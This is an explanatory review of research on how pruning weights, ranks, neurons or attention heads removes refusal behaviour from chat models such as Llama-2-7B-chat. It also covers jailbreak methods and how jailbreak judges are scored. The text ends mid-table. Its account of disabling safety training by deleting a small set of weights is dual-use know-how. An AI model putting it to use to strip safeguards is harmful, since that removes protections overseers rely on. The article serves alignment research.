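# Pruning and the brittleness of safety alignment in language models

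## How pruning works and how refusal is trained and measured

Pruning removes parts of a neural network, usually to make the network smaller or faster. Its simplest form sets some of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to zero. Engineers have used pruning to compress networks since the 1980s. More recently, researchers have used it to study safety alignment, the training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests. The method resembles lesion studies in neuroscience. Researchers disable a chosen set of weights, then check whether the model still refuses and whether it can still do everything else.

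Studies so far disagree about how pruning affects refusal. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, reported that refusal in two chat models depends on a small set of weights, and that removing them leaves most other abilities intact. Other researchers dispute that any such "safety region" stays the same from one measurement to the next. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, found that moderate pruning can make a model refuse more often. Others argue that the ability to produce harmful content can be removed cleanly, while refusal is more entangled with the rest of the model. Some of this disagreement arises because pruning methods rank weights differently and because researchers' ways of counting refusals can classify the same answer in opposite ways.

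### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The main one used in the early pruning studies is Llama-2-7B-chat, a chat model from Meta with about seven billion weights. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, which in Llama-2-7B-chat is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each vector passes through a stack of blocks, of which Llama-2-7B-chat has 32. A block contains an attention layer, which brings information from earlier positions into the vector at each position, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position on its own.

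Language models compute mostly by matrix multiplication. A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. Row i of W holds the weights that produce output i, and column j holds the weights that multiply input j. Pruning methods concentrate on these matrices because they hold around 99% of a model's parameters, according to Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*.

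A weight is a single entry W_ij. A neuron is a hidden unit of the MLP, and deleting one removes a row of the matrix that leads into the hidden layer and the matching column of the matrix that leads out. An attention head is a larger unit. Each attention layer runs several heads in parallel, which perform the same operation with different slices of the attention matrices. Llama-2-7B-chat has 32 heads per block and 1,024 in all. "Layer" can mean one matrix, one attention or MLP part, or a whole block.

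Dividing a matrix by rank is different from all of these. Any matrix is a sum of matrices that are each the product of one column vector and one row vector, and its rank is the smallest number of such matrices needed. Subtracting one of them typically changes every weight a little and sets none to zero.

Wei and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single weight. Their formula scores each entry W_ij, and their best-known figure, that safety-critical regions make up about 3% of the model, is a share of weights. A reader who takes "neuron" in its usual sense will think they claim that deleting 3% of the hidden units can remove refusal. Because their method ranks weights within each row, the selected weights can be scattered over nearly every row without any whole unit being removed. Even 3% of a seven-billion-weight model is about 200 million weights. Their other figure, 2.5%, is a share of ranks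 (fewer than 100 out of 4,096) and does not convert into a share of weights.

### Choosing what to remove

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in a matrix. It does the least damage for a given sparsity (the share of weights set to zero), but most hardware gains little from it because the matrix keeps its shape. Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns, heads or layers, leaving smaller matrices that run faster on any machine. However, it either lowers accuracy more or requires a good deal of retraining. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), for instance, combines structured pruning of a Polish-language model with distillation, in which the smaller model learns to imitate the larger one.

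The 2:4 pattern is a compromise. In every run of four consecutive weights, two must be zero, a regularity that NVIDIA's sparse tensor cores can exploit. (Papers disagree on whether the first number in such patterns counts the zeros or the survivors. For 2:4 it makes no difference.)

Pruning methods need a way to decide which weights matter least. Magnitude pruning scores each weight by its absolute size, |W_ij|, and removes those with the lowest scores. It needs no data and worked well on older, smaller networks, but it does badly on large language models. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) applied it to OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, and found that it preserved accuracy only up to 10% sparsity and that accuracy collapsed beyond 30%.

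The trouble is that a weight acts by multiplying an input, and the inputs differ enormously in scale. Sun and colleagues point to earlier work which found that, once models reach about six billion parameters, a handful of features take values around 100 times larger than the rest, and that zeroing those features badly degrades the model. A small weight on a loud input can matter more than a large weight on a quiet one. Their method, Wanda (for "pruning by weights and activations"), therefore multiplies the two:

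S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

Here ‖X_j‖₂ is the norm of input j, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all tokens in the calibration data. The calibration data are sample texts run through the model once. Wanda then removes the lowest-scoring share of the weights in each row.

A row of four weights shows the difference:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
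| Weight | 0.5 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Input norm | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Wanda score | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Row after magnitude pruning | 0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Row after Wanda | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

At 50% sparsity, each method removes two of the four weights. Both remove the 0.1. Magnitude pruning also removes the 0.5, while Wanda removes the −2.0, the largest weight in the row by magnitude, because its input activations are so small. If the four inputs are uncorrelated, the squared error in the row's output is the sum of the squares of the removed Wanda scores, which is 4.09 for magnitude pruning and 1.09 for Wanda.

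Sun and colleagues found that ranking weights within each row worked consistently better for language models than ranking them across a whole layer, even with plain magnitude scores. They saw no such trend in image classifiers.

SparseGPT, the method of Frantar and Alistarh, starts from an explicit objective. It looks for a mask M of zeros and ones, and for new values Ŵ of the surviving weights, that change the layer's output on the calibration data as little as possible:

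minimize ‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Finding the best mask and the best values together is computationally intractable, so SparseGPT approximates. It works through the matrix in blocks of columns, typically 128 at a time, and scores each weight by

S_ij = W_ij² / [(H + λI)⁻¹]_jj

H is the table of inner products between the inputs, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. If the inputs are uncorrelated and λ = 0, the SparseGPT score is the square of the Wanda score, so SparseGPT would pick the same two weights in the row above.

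After removing a weight, SparseGPT adjusts the weights it has not yet processed to compensate for the loss. Suppose input 2 were always a quarter of input 3. Removing the −2.0 weight would then take away −0.5 times input 3, and lowering the third weight from 1.0 to 0.5 would restore the output exactly. Wanda leaves the surviving weights unchanged, so anything a Wanda-pruned model does comes from weights it already had. This is an advantage for anyone using pruning as a measurement.

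SparseGPT and Wanda perform similarly on ordinary tasks. Sun and colleagues pruned half the weights of LLaMA-7B and measured average accuracy on seven benchmarks. The intact model scored 60.0%, SparseGPT 54.9%, Wanda 54.2% and magnitude pruning 46.9%. Llama-2-70B, ten times the size, only fell from 67.1% to 67.0% under Wanda. Pruning in the 2:4 pattern lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 59.7% to 48.8%, while unstructured Wanda at the same sparsity lowered it to 56.2%. Wei and colleagues and Hasan and colleagues all worked with models of 7 or 13 billion weights, a size at which removing half the weights noticeably lowers accuracy.

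These methods are used outside research. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) notes that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, supports all three, and that removing 50% of the weights is a common target.

Which weights Wanda and SparseGPT remove depends on the calibration data. Sun and colleagues used 128 sequences from C4, a large collection of web text. Such text may contain no requests that the model should refuse, so a weight that matters only for refusal might score low and be pruned early. Wei and colleagues used this dependence to look for weights specific to refusal. They calibrated on harmful requests paired with refusals, mainly with a gradient-based score called SNIP, and then excluded the weights that ordinary tasks also need.

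### How a model learns to refuse

A model fresh from pretraining continues text. It has no settled habit of declining, and developers instil one with further training. In supervised fine-tuning they collect example requests together with the responses they want, and adjust the weights to make those responses more probable. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) gives the standard loss, which sums over the examples

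−log p(response | system prompt, request)

where the system prompt is the developer's standing instruction to the model. For safety training the request is harmful and the response is a refusal.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn a higher predicted reward. If raters prefer a refusal over an answer that gives harmful instructions, the refusal earns a higher predicted reward. Direct preference optimization uses the same kind of pairs but raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a reward model. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists both among the common approaches to safety training, along with a variant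 of RLHF in which an AI system supplies the comparisons.

None of these procedures specifies which weights should produce refusal. The loss depends only on the model's outputs, and the training algorithm changes whichever weights reduce it. Refusal could end up in a small set of weights or spread across all of them, so researchers have to examine the trained model to find out.

The amount of training also varies widely. Llama-2-7B-chat was trained with instruction tuning and then repeated rounds of RLHF on safety data. Hasan and colleagues compared it with Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2, two chat models of the same size that had fine-tuning but no RLHF. Wei and colleagues studied only the Llama-2 chat family, citing the shortage of strongly aligned models with public weights. Their findings about refusal may not hold for models with less refusal training, or for later models trained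 differently.

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a change to how the model samples its words, that gets an aligned model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a role-playing story, and others append a string of characters found by an optimization algorithm. Wei and colleagues tested their pruned models on plain harmful requests, on requests with such strings appended, and under manipulated sampling. If a pruned model answers the plain requests, its refusal is largely gone. Answering under a jailbreak is weaker evidence of damage, because the refusal could often be bypassed before any pruning.

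### Counting refusals

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues, simplified,

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(answer, request)

where N is the number of test prompts and c is 1 if a judge decides that the answer carries out the harmful request, and 0 otherwise. Studies report ASR even when nobody is attacking anything and the model is merely receiving plain requests.

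Studies often measure refusal with two sets of prompts, AdvBench and HEx-PHI. AdvBench has 520 harmful instructions written by a language model. The set is repetitive, and 24 of the instructions are requests for much the same thing. HEx-PHI originally had 330 instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, but recent studies use a version with 300 in ten categories. Studies that use the same prompts may still report ASRs that aren't comparable. For example, *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) generates answers to each HEx-PHI instruction under 49 sampling settings and scores only the most misaligned one, so its ASR is a worst case.

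Most of the difficulty, though, lies in c. The oldest judge, which also takes the least compute, is a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". An attack counts as a success if the answer contains none of them. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* documents errors in both directions. Asked for an article tying vaccines to autism, a model wrote one reporting that the evidence shows no link, and this counted as a successful attack because it contained no listed phrase. Another answer gave full instructions for a crime but counted as a refusal because its closing warning contained the word "illegal", which was on the list.

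For pruning, gibberish is the worse problem. A model so damaged that it emits random words will never say "I'm sorry", so phrase matching will give it an ASR of 100%. One comparison by Wei and colleagues, who used phrase matching, shows the problem. When they removed the weights with the highest safety scores without first sparing those needed for ordinary tasks, Llama-2-7B-chat no longer refused at all, but its average accuracy on six benchmarks also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Blind guessing would score roughly 0.37 on these benchmarks, which are multiple-choice tests with mostly two or four options, so the model could no longer do much of anything. Wei and colleagues recognise this, which is why they went on to separate safety from utility, the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

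Trained classifiers agree with human judgments more often than phrase matching does. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-2 model to decide whether an answer exhibits the harmful behaviour, and it matched human labels 93% of the time, compared with 70% for AdvBench-style phrase matching. They count a clear attempt at the behaviour as a success for the attacker even if the attempt fails, for example because the code has bugs, so that the model's competence doesn't affect the measurement of its safety.

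Graded judges bring competence back in. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, have a language model rate each answer on whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is, and combine the ratings as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

with the last two rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Against the median rating of five human labellers, phrase matching overstated harm by 0.48 on a scale of 0 to 1, while the StrongREJECT rubric was off by 0.01.

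Applied as intended, the three kinds of judge treat the same answers as follows:

| Answer to a harmful request | Phrase matching | HarmBench classifier | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | Failure | Failure | 0 |
| Gibberish | Success | Failure | 0 |
| Real attempt, full of mistakes | Success | Success | Low to middling |
| Full instructions plus a warning that contains a listed phrase | Failure | Success | High |

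StrongREJECT gives gibberish a 0, the same score as a refusal. This is reasonable because nonsense helps nobody, but someone who pruned a model until it produced gibberish, and looked only at the StrongREJECT score, could conclude that pruning had made it safe. Hasan and colleagues avoid this problem. Their judge sorts answers into refused, incomplete and correct, and counts irrelevant or inadequate attempts as successful jailbreaks, so a breakdown in the model would tend to raise their ASR.

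Utility benchmarks are the obvious check on a pruned model's general ability, and a pruning result without one is close to uninterpretable. But they are imperfect, because picking the most likely of four options is easier than writing a coherent page, and a pruned model might keep the first ability after losing much of the second.

Phrase matching is still in use. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) dropped it after frequent misjudgments in pilot runs, and *JailMeter* (2026) describes language-model judges as the mainstream method. But *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases as its primary metric, alongside a language-model judge, because the list costs nothing to run on some 215,000 answers.

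Newer judges are not always reliable either. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested the HarmBench classifier and three small general-purpose models on 596 answers that people had already labelled. The classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers but also flagged a fair number of harmless ones. The general-purpose models caught 65%, 17% and 6%. Gao's figures imply that the human labellers found about 45% of the answers harmful, and that the four judges would have reported attack success rates of roughly 53%, 36%, 8% and 3%. Gao did not tune the instructions given to the small models, and larger judges can do much better. In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

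Papers that use the same rubric can still count different answers as harmful. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* uses GPT-4 to grade answers from 1 to 5 and counts only the 5s as harmful, whereas Egashira and colleagues use the same grading prompt with another model and count the 4s as well. A ten-point gap in the rate of harmful answers between two pruning papers with different judges may therefore come from the judging alone. A rise from near 0 to above 90% under one judge, in a model that still performs well on other tasks, is much harder to dismiss.

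## The case that refusal depends on a small set of separable weights

Wei and colleagues were the first to argue that refusal depends on a small set of weights that can be removed with little effect on the rest of the model. They posted their paper in February 2024 and published it that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their evidence comes from two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat, which Meta released in July 2023 and which are now several generations old.

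Researchers looked for the smallest set of weights whose removal would make a model answer harmful requests while leaving its other abilities mostly intact. This is difficult because refusing draws on ordinary abilities. To refuse a request for the steps of a fraud, a model has to understand the request, recognise that fraud is illegal, and write a sentence declining it. A weight that helps with any of this matters for refusal, but it may matter just as much for summarising a newspaper article.

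### Scoring weights by their effect on refusal

Wei and colleagues collected examples of refusal by running Llama-2-7B-chat on 420 of AdvBench's 520 harmful instructions and keeping 7,220 responses in which it refused. They set aside the other 100 instructions for testing. For ordinary behaviour, they used about 46,000 instruction-answer pairs from Alpaca-Cleaned, a public training set, after filtering out anything related to safety. Each scoring run used a sample of 128 pairs.

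Their main importance score, SNIP, is older than large language models. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, devised it to prune a network once, before any training. The score starts from the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, with refusals as the responses:

L = −log p(refusal | request)

If setting a weight to zero would change this loss a lot, the weight matters for refusal. Checking this directly would mean running the model once for each of its seven billion weights, so SNIP estimates the change from the slope of the loss:

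L(with W_ij = 0) − L ≈ −W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij

The gradient ∂L/∂W_ij is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, and a single backward pass computes it for every weight. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −W_ij, so the estimated change in loss is −W_ij times the gradient. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes an equivalent derivation in which each weight has a switch that is 1 when the weight is on and 0 when it is off. SNIP measures how fast the loss changes as the switch begins to move from 1, and uses that rate to estimate the effect of moving it all the way to 0.

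Wei and colleagues take the absolute value of this estimate for each example and then average:

I(W_ij) = average over examples of |W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij|

If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is 0.2, setting the weight to zero should lower the loss by 0.1, making the refusal slightly more probable. If the weight were −0.5 with the same gradient, setting it to zero should raise the loss by 0.1, making the refusal slightly less probable. Both weights score 0.1. A weight can therefore score high whether it supports or opposes refusal, and some of the weights that Wei and colleagues removed may have made refusal less probable.

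Keeping the sign causes a problem when the model itself generates the refusals. If a model samples answers according to its own probabilities, the signed gradients of this loss average to exactly zero over many answers, for every weight. With a finite sample, the average is largely noise. This may be why Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, could not properly remove refusal when they applied signed scores to refusals. Taking absolute values before averaging avoids the cancellation.

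SNIP can also be wrong about a single weight. If the loss were (1 − w)² and the weight stood at w = 1, the slope and the score would both be zero, yet removing the weight would raise the loss from 0 to 1. And the score is calculated for each weight separately, while Wei and colleagues removed up to about 200 million together. The score is best treated as a way to shortlist weights, and the evidence comes from removing those weights and seeing what the model does.

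The researchers drew up the list of weights in two ways, once from whole refusals and once from only the opening words, such as "I am sorry". Both lists gave a similar trade-off between lost refusal and lost accuracy. The researchers also tried Wanda scores, but used SNIP for the main experiment because it had done slightly better in early trials.

### Sparing the weights that ordinary tasks need

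Removing all the weights with the highest safety scores severely damages the model, reducing accuracy from 0.58 to about 0.35. Removing just the most safety-relevant rank out of 4,096 has a similar effect, reducing accuracy to 0.38. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model in this state can no longer write grammatical sentences, including refusals.

Their remedy is to score every weight twice, on the refusals and on the ordinary answers, and to remove only weights that rank high on the first list and not on the second. In their notation,

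S(p, q) = Sˢ(q) − Sᵘ(p)

where Sˢ(q) is the top q% of weights in each row by safety score, Sᵘ(p) is the top p% by utility score, and the minus sign means set difference: everything in the first set that is not in the second.

Take a row of eight weights, with the top three on each list:

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 9 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
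| Utility score | 10 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| In the safety top three | yes | | yes | | yes | | | |
| In the utility top three | yes | | | yes | | | yes | |
| Removed | | | yes | | yes | | | |

Weight 1 has the highest safety score, but it stays because it also has the highest utility score. Pruning removes weights 3 and 5. Removing weight 5 reduces utility somewhat, since its utility score is the fourth highest in the row, just below the cutoff for protection. Protecting four weights instead of three would keep it, but it would also leave more of the refusal behaviour in place. Wei and colleagues searched over many combinations of p and q to map this trade-off.

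In the settings where Wei and colleagues removed between 1% and 3% of the 7B model's weights, roughly half to two thirds of the top safety weights were also top utility weights, so the procedure spared them. If the two lists were unrelated, the share would have been under a tenth. The weights that Wei and colleagues call safety-critical are therefore the ones left after subtracting a large overlap, not the ones that matter most for refusal.

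For ranks, the corresponding method has two steps. The first, which Wei and colleagues call ActSVD, feeds the example answers through a weight matrix and looks at the outputs. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the direction in which these outputs are largest overall, then the largest direction at right angles to it, and so on. Keeping only the part of the matrix that writes into the top few directions gives the closest possible imitation of its outputs at that rank. Wei and colleagues do this once with refusals and once with ordinary answers. They then compute

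ΔW = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W

and subtract ΔW from W. Here Πˢ keeps only the directions that matter for refusals, and I − Πᵘ discards the directions that matter for ordinary answers. What remains is the part of the matrix that writes into refusal directions at right angles to the utility ones.

For example, suppose a matrix has three outputs, refusals mainly use outputs 2 and 3, and ordinary answers mainly use outputs 1 and 2. ΔW is then the third row of the matrix, and subtracting it sets output 3 to zero while leaving the other two unchanged. In a real model, the important directions are mixtures of thousands of outputs. Wei and colleagues were interested in ranks partly because LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that takes little compute, also adds a low-rank matrix to the weights.

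### What happened to refusal

Wei and colleagues tested each pruned model on the 100 reserved instructions under three conditions. The first used a plain request with a system prompt. The second dropped the system prompt and appended one of three strings that an optimization algorithm had found in advance. The third dropped both the system prompt and the usual chat formatting, sampled five answers, and counted the attack as a success if any of them complied with the instruction. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the best settings they list, along with average accuracy.

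| Model and removal | Plain request | Appended string | Manipulated sampling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, under 1% of weights | 0.06–0.21 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.84–0.89 | 0.54–0.58 |
| 7B, 1–3% of weights | 0.70–0.92 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.51–0.53 |
| 7B, under 2.5% of ranks | 0.65–0.71 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.88–0.94 | 0.57–0.59 |
| 13B, under 1% of weights | 0.13–0.30 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.83–0.91 | 0.60 |
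| 13B, under 2.5% of ranks | 0.30–0.91 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.52–0.62 |

Before pruning, the attack success rate on plain requests was 0. The best-known summary of the paper is that it rose from 0 to over 90% with the removal of less than 3% of the weights, and this did happen. Removing 2.4% of the 7B model's weights brought it to 0.92, and removing 1.7% of the 13B model's brought it to 0.96. For comparison, removing 10% of the 7B model's weights at random pushed accuracy below 0.5, though it noticeably weakened refusal too. (Removing the weights with the lowest safety scores slightly increased the 7B model's resistance to jailbreaks.)

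After less than 1% of the weights were pruned, the models still refused most plain requests but lost nearly all their resistance to jailbreaks. A developer who tested only plain requests might conclude that little had changed. The 13B model is the clearest example. The appended strings, which came from attacks on smaller models, never worked on it before pruning but worked on more than 80% of requests afterward. Some of the apparent fragility in the other two columns comes from the test conditions, because the jailbreak tests leave out the system prompt and the sampling test gives the attacker five tries.

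Removing ranks preserved accuracy better than removing weights in the 7B model. In the example Wei and colleagues highlight, removing only a few of the 4,096 ranks gave attack success rates of 0.71 on plain requests, 0.97 with appended strings and 0.91 under manipulated sampling, while accuracy stayed at the intact model's 0.58. In the 13B model, removing ranks either kept accuracy at 0.60 or above with an attack success rate of at most 0.41 on plain requests, or raised that rate to 0.91 while accuracy fell to 0.52.

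Wei and colleagues compared these methods with probing, a more familiar way of locating a behaviour inside a network. They ran 420 harmful and 420 harmless instructions through the model, recorded the output of every attention head, and trained a linear classifier on each head's output to tell the two kinds apart. For about half of the 7B model's 1,024 heads, the classifier was more than 95% accurate, and the lowest accuracy was 78%. They then removed between 10 and 300 of the heads with the most accurate classifiers. At any given level of accuracy on ordinary tasks, the model answered fewer harmful requests with these heads removed than it did with the set difference method.

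Information about whether a request is harmful seems to be available almost everywhere in the network, so finding it in a head is weak evidence that the model relies on that head to refuse. The ranking among heads may also be close to arbitrary, since hundreds of them score above 95%. Removing a whole head takes out many weights that have nothing to do with refusal, which is one reason Wei and colleagues argue for working with single weights or ranks.

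Wei and colleagues also measured where in the network safety and utility overlap most. For each weight matrix, they took the top safety weights and the top utility weights and computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either. The index was lower in the MLP layers than in the attention layers, and a similar comparison of the most important directions showed the same pattern. They take this as a sign that different behaviours are more separate in MLP layers, and they suggest that future probing work should look there.

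### How much utility survives

The published abstract states that removal compromises safety "without significantly impacting utility". Whether this is fair depends on which result one has in mind. In their main plots, Wei and colleagues treat an average accuracy above 0.5 as acceptable, against 0.58 for the intact 7B model. A drop of eight points sounds modest, but blind guessing already scores 0.375, since three of the six tasks have two options and three have four. A model at the floor therefore keeps

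(0.50 − 0.375) / (0.58 − 0.375) ≈ 0.61

or about 60% of its above-chance accuracy. (The main text also mentions a seventh task with four options. Including it changes the answer to 64%.) The model with an attack success rate of 0.92 on plain requests has an accuracy of 0.51, which works out at about 66%. It has lost a third of what it could do on these tests.

When Sun and colleagues used ordinary pruning to remove half the weights of Llama-2-7B, the base model for Meta's 7B chat version, average accuracy on a similar set of tasks fell by 3.5 points. Wei and colleagues removed only 2.4% of the chat model's weights, and accuracy fell by seven points. The weights they removed scored lower on utility than the ones they protected, but still mattered to the model's accuracy.

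The evidence for the two halves of the headline claim therefore comes from different experiments. When removing weights from the 7B model pushed the attack success rate on plain requests above 0.9, accuracy fell considerably, and when accuracy stayed at 0.58, the rate was only 0.06. The rank example comes closest to supporting both halves at once, with a rate of 0.71 and no loss of accuracy. It is the paper's best evidence that refusal can be separated from the rest of the model, although it did not remove refusal completely.

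Phrase matching adds further uncertainty because it can count gibberish as a successful jailbreak. Orgad and colleagues found that a phrase-matching judge made this error on degenerate, off-topic text from models they had pruned for another purpose. A model that has lost a third of its above-chance accuracy might produce some text of this kind. This objection applies less to the rank example, where the model's accuracy is intact.

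Orgad and colleagues, including two of the original authors, have since repeated the refusal pruning on newer models with a better judge. Their models date from 2024, so they are not current either, but they come from two developers. The table shows the results for refusal and several measures of general ability.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, intact | Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | Qwen2.5-14B, intact | Qwen2.5-14B, pruned |
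|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy on the six multiple-choice tasks | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) | 6.8 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 6.7 |

These models kept about 92% of their above-chance accuracy on the same six tasks, far more than Llama-2-7B-chat kept when it lost most of its refusals. Their answers were also intelligible. On plain requests from HEx-PHI, which was not used to choose the weights, the StrongREJECT score rose from 0.03 to 0.69 for the Llama model and from 0.09 to 0.67 for the Qwen model. This result also addresses a concern about the original experiment, which used instructions from the same repetitive set both to choose the weights and to test them.

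The last two rows of the table, however, show that both models answered fewer trivia questions correctly and became worse at predicting ordinary text, which is what perplexity measures. The multiple-choice average barely reflects either change.

The damage to the models' ability to judge harm is more serious. When Orgad and colleagues asked the models whether given requests were harmful, the pruned Llama model called 63% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. The pruned Qwen model recognised only 18% of harmful requests, down from 99%. When asked to explain why a request was harmful, the Qwen model wrote fluent nonsense. For example, it objected to a request about software piracy because "pirate software" might mean games about pirates. Benchmarks of general ability contain no questions like these, so a model can pass them while losing an ability closely related to refusal. Wei and colleagues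 showed that refusal separates fairly well from multiple-choice reasoning, but it seems to separate much less well from judging what is harmful.

### From sparsity to brittleness

Wei and colleagues set out to explain why safety training is so easy to undo. They reason that if refusal depends on only a small part of the network, an attacker has to disable only that part. They found that the critical regions make up about 3% of weights or 2.5% of ranks, and they suggest that this sparsity may explain the brittleness. It could also serve, they suggest, as a "model-intrinsic metric" of how brittle a model's safety training is, alongside red teaming (testing by people who try to make the model misbehave). They also suggest that training which makes the safety-critical regions harder to isolate might produce safer models.

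The hedging is appropriate because the argument has a gap. Jailbreaking a model with a prompt changes none of its weights. Fine-tuning does change weights, but it need not change the safety-critical ones, and when Wei and colleagues froze those, fine-tuning still undid refusal in nearly every case. The best evidence linking sparsity to jailbreaks is that removing less than 1% of the weights left plain refusals mostly intact but took away resistance to appended strings. This suggests that the two kinds of weakness have something in common, but it does not show that one causes the other.

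Wei and colleagues tested only two models, which came from the same company and had similar training, and they acknowledge that models aligned in other ways may behave differently. Showing that sparsity tracks brittleness would require measuring both across models that range from fragile to robust. Wei and colleagues also did not apply the procedure to other behaviours, so it is hard to say whether 3% is an unusually small share.

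The percentage depends on the method, too. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, found that the procedure selects sets of weights that only partly overlap when the example refusals come from different datasets. Orgad and colleagues removed refusal with a different set altogether. They scored weights on harmful answers instead of refusals, kept the sign of each score, and removed weights that suppressed those answers. The refusal rate fell to 0.06 in the Llama model and 0.04 in the Qwen model, while accuracy on the multiple-choice tasks stayed within a point of the original. Wei and colleagues' method removes about 2,600 times as many weights to get a similar effect.

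This makes the case for a small set stronger than it was in 2024, at least if "small" refers to the number of weights one has to remove. It also means that the 3% was the amount one particular method had to remove, not a measurement of how much of the network refusal needs.

It is unclear how much the two sets overlap. Orgad and colleagues report an overlap of 0.02% in the Llama model and describe it as near zero. But one set is about 2,600 times larger than the other, so if the figure is a Jaccard index, which they use elsewhere in the paper, it could not exceed about 0.04% even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. A Jaccard index of 0.02% would mean that about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger one, and that most of what Wei and colleagues' method removes may be unnecessary. If the figure is instead a share of the smaller set, the two sets have almost nothing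 in common, and refusal can be broken in at least two separate places.

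## Evidence from neurons, attention heads, layers and activation directions

If removing either of two barely overlapping sets of weights breaks refusal, neither set can be the only place in the model where refusal is located. Researchers have also looked for refusal in larger units (neurons, attention heads and whole layers) and in directions in the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Most linked refusal to a small part of the model or its activations, but it is less clear that they found the same thing, partly because they ran two different kinds of experiment.

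A component is necessary for refusal if the model stops refusing without it, and sufficient if activating it makes the model refuse something it would otherwise answer. If a model refuses only when units A and B are both active, each unit is necessary but neither is sufficient. If either unit alone can trigger refusal, both are sufficient but neither is necessary, and a researcher who removes them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

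### Neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, tested whether certain neurons are sufficient for safe behavior. They fine-tuned three base models (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, each with about seven billion weights) to follow instructions, then trained a copy of each further for safety. They ran both versions on the same text and gave each MLP neuron a change score, the root mean square difference between its activations in the two versions.

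The researchers then had the less safe version write answers. Before each new token, they ran the safer version on the same text and copied the activations of its top-scoring neurons into the less safe one. A separate model rated the answers for harm. Copying the activations of 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, recovered over 90% of the safer version's score. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons from each layer had no effect. When the researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, the lists of neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

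The 90% figure depends on how one calculates it. On one set of harmful questions, where lower scores are safer, Gemma scored −8.2 before safety training, −13.6 after it, and −12.6 with the copied activations. The score with copied activations is 93% of the score after training, but copying closed only 81% of the gap between the scores before and after training. On HarmBench and on a collection of jailbreak prompts, it closed between 71% and 82% of the gap in all three models, which is still a large effect for so few neurons.

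However, the design favours MLP neurons. The safety training could only rescale activations inside the MLP layers, so any difference between the two versions had to begin there. The copied activations also came from a complete, safety-trained model running alongside, so the test cannot distinguish a neuron that contributes to a decision from one that only passes on a decision computed earlier in the network.

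Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, tested whether particular neurons are necessary for safety. They count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, in attention layers as well as MLPs. For each harmful request, they measured how much switching off a neuron changed its layer's output, and they selected the neurons that had a large effect on every request. They then switched off selected neurons amounting to about 0.5% of the total and, as a control, an equal number chosen at random. The table gives the average attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests and the accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

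| Model and measure | Intact | Random neurons off | Safety neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, attack success | 4.2% | 6.0% | 87.2% |
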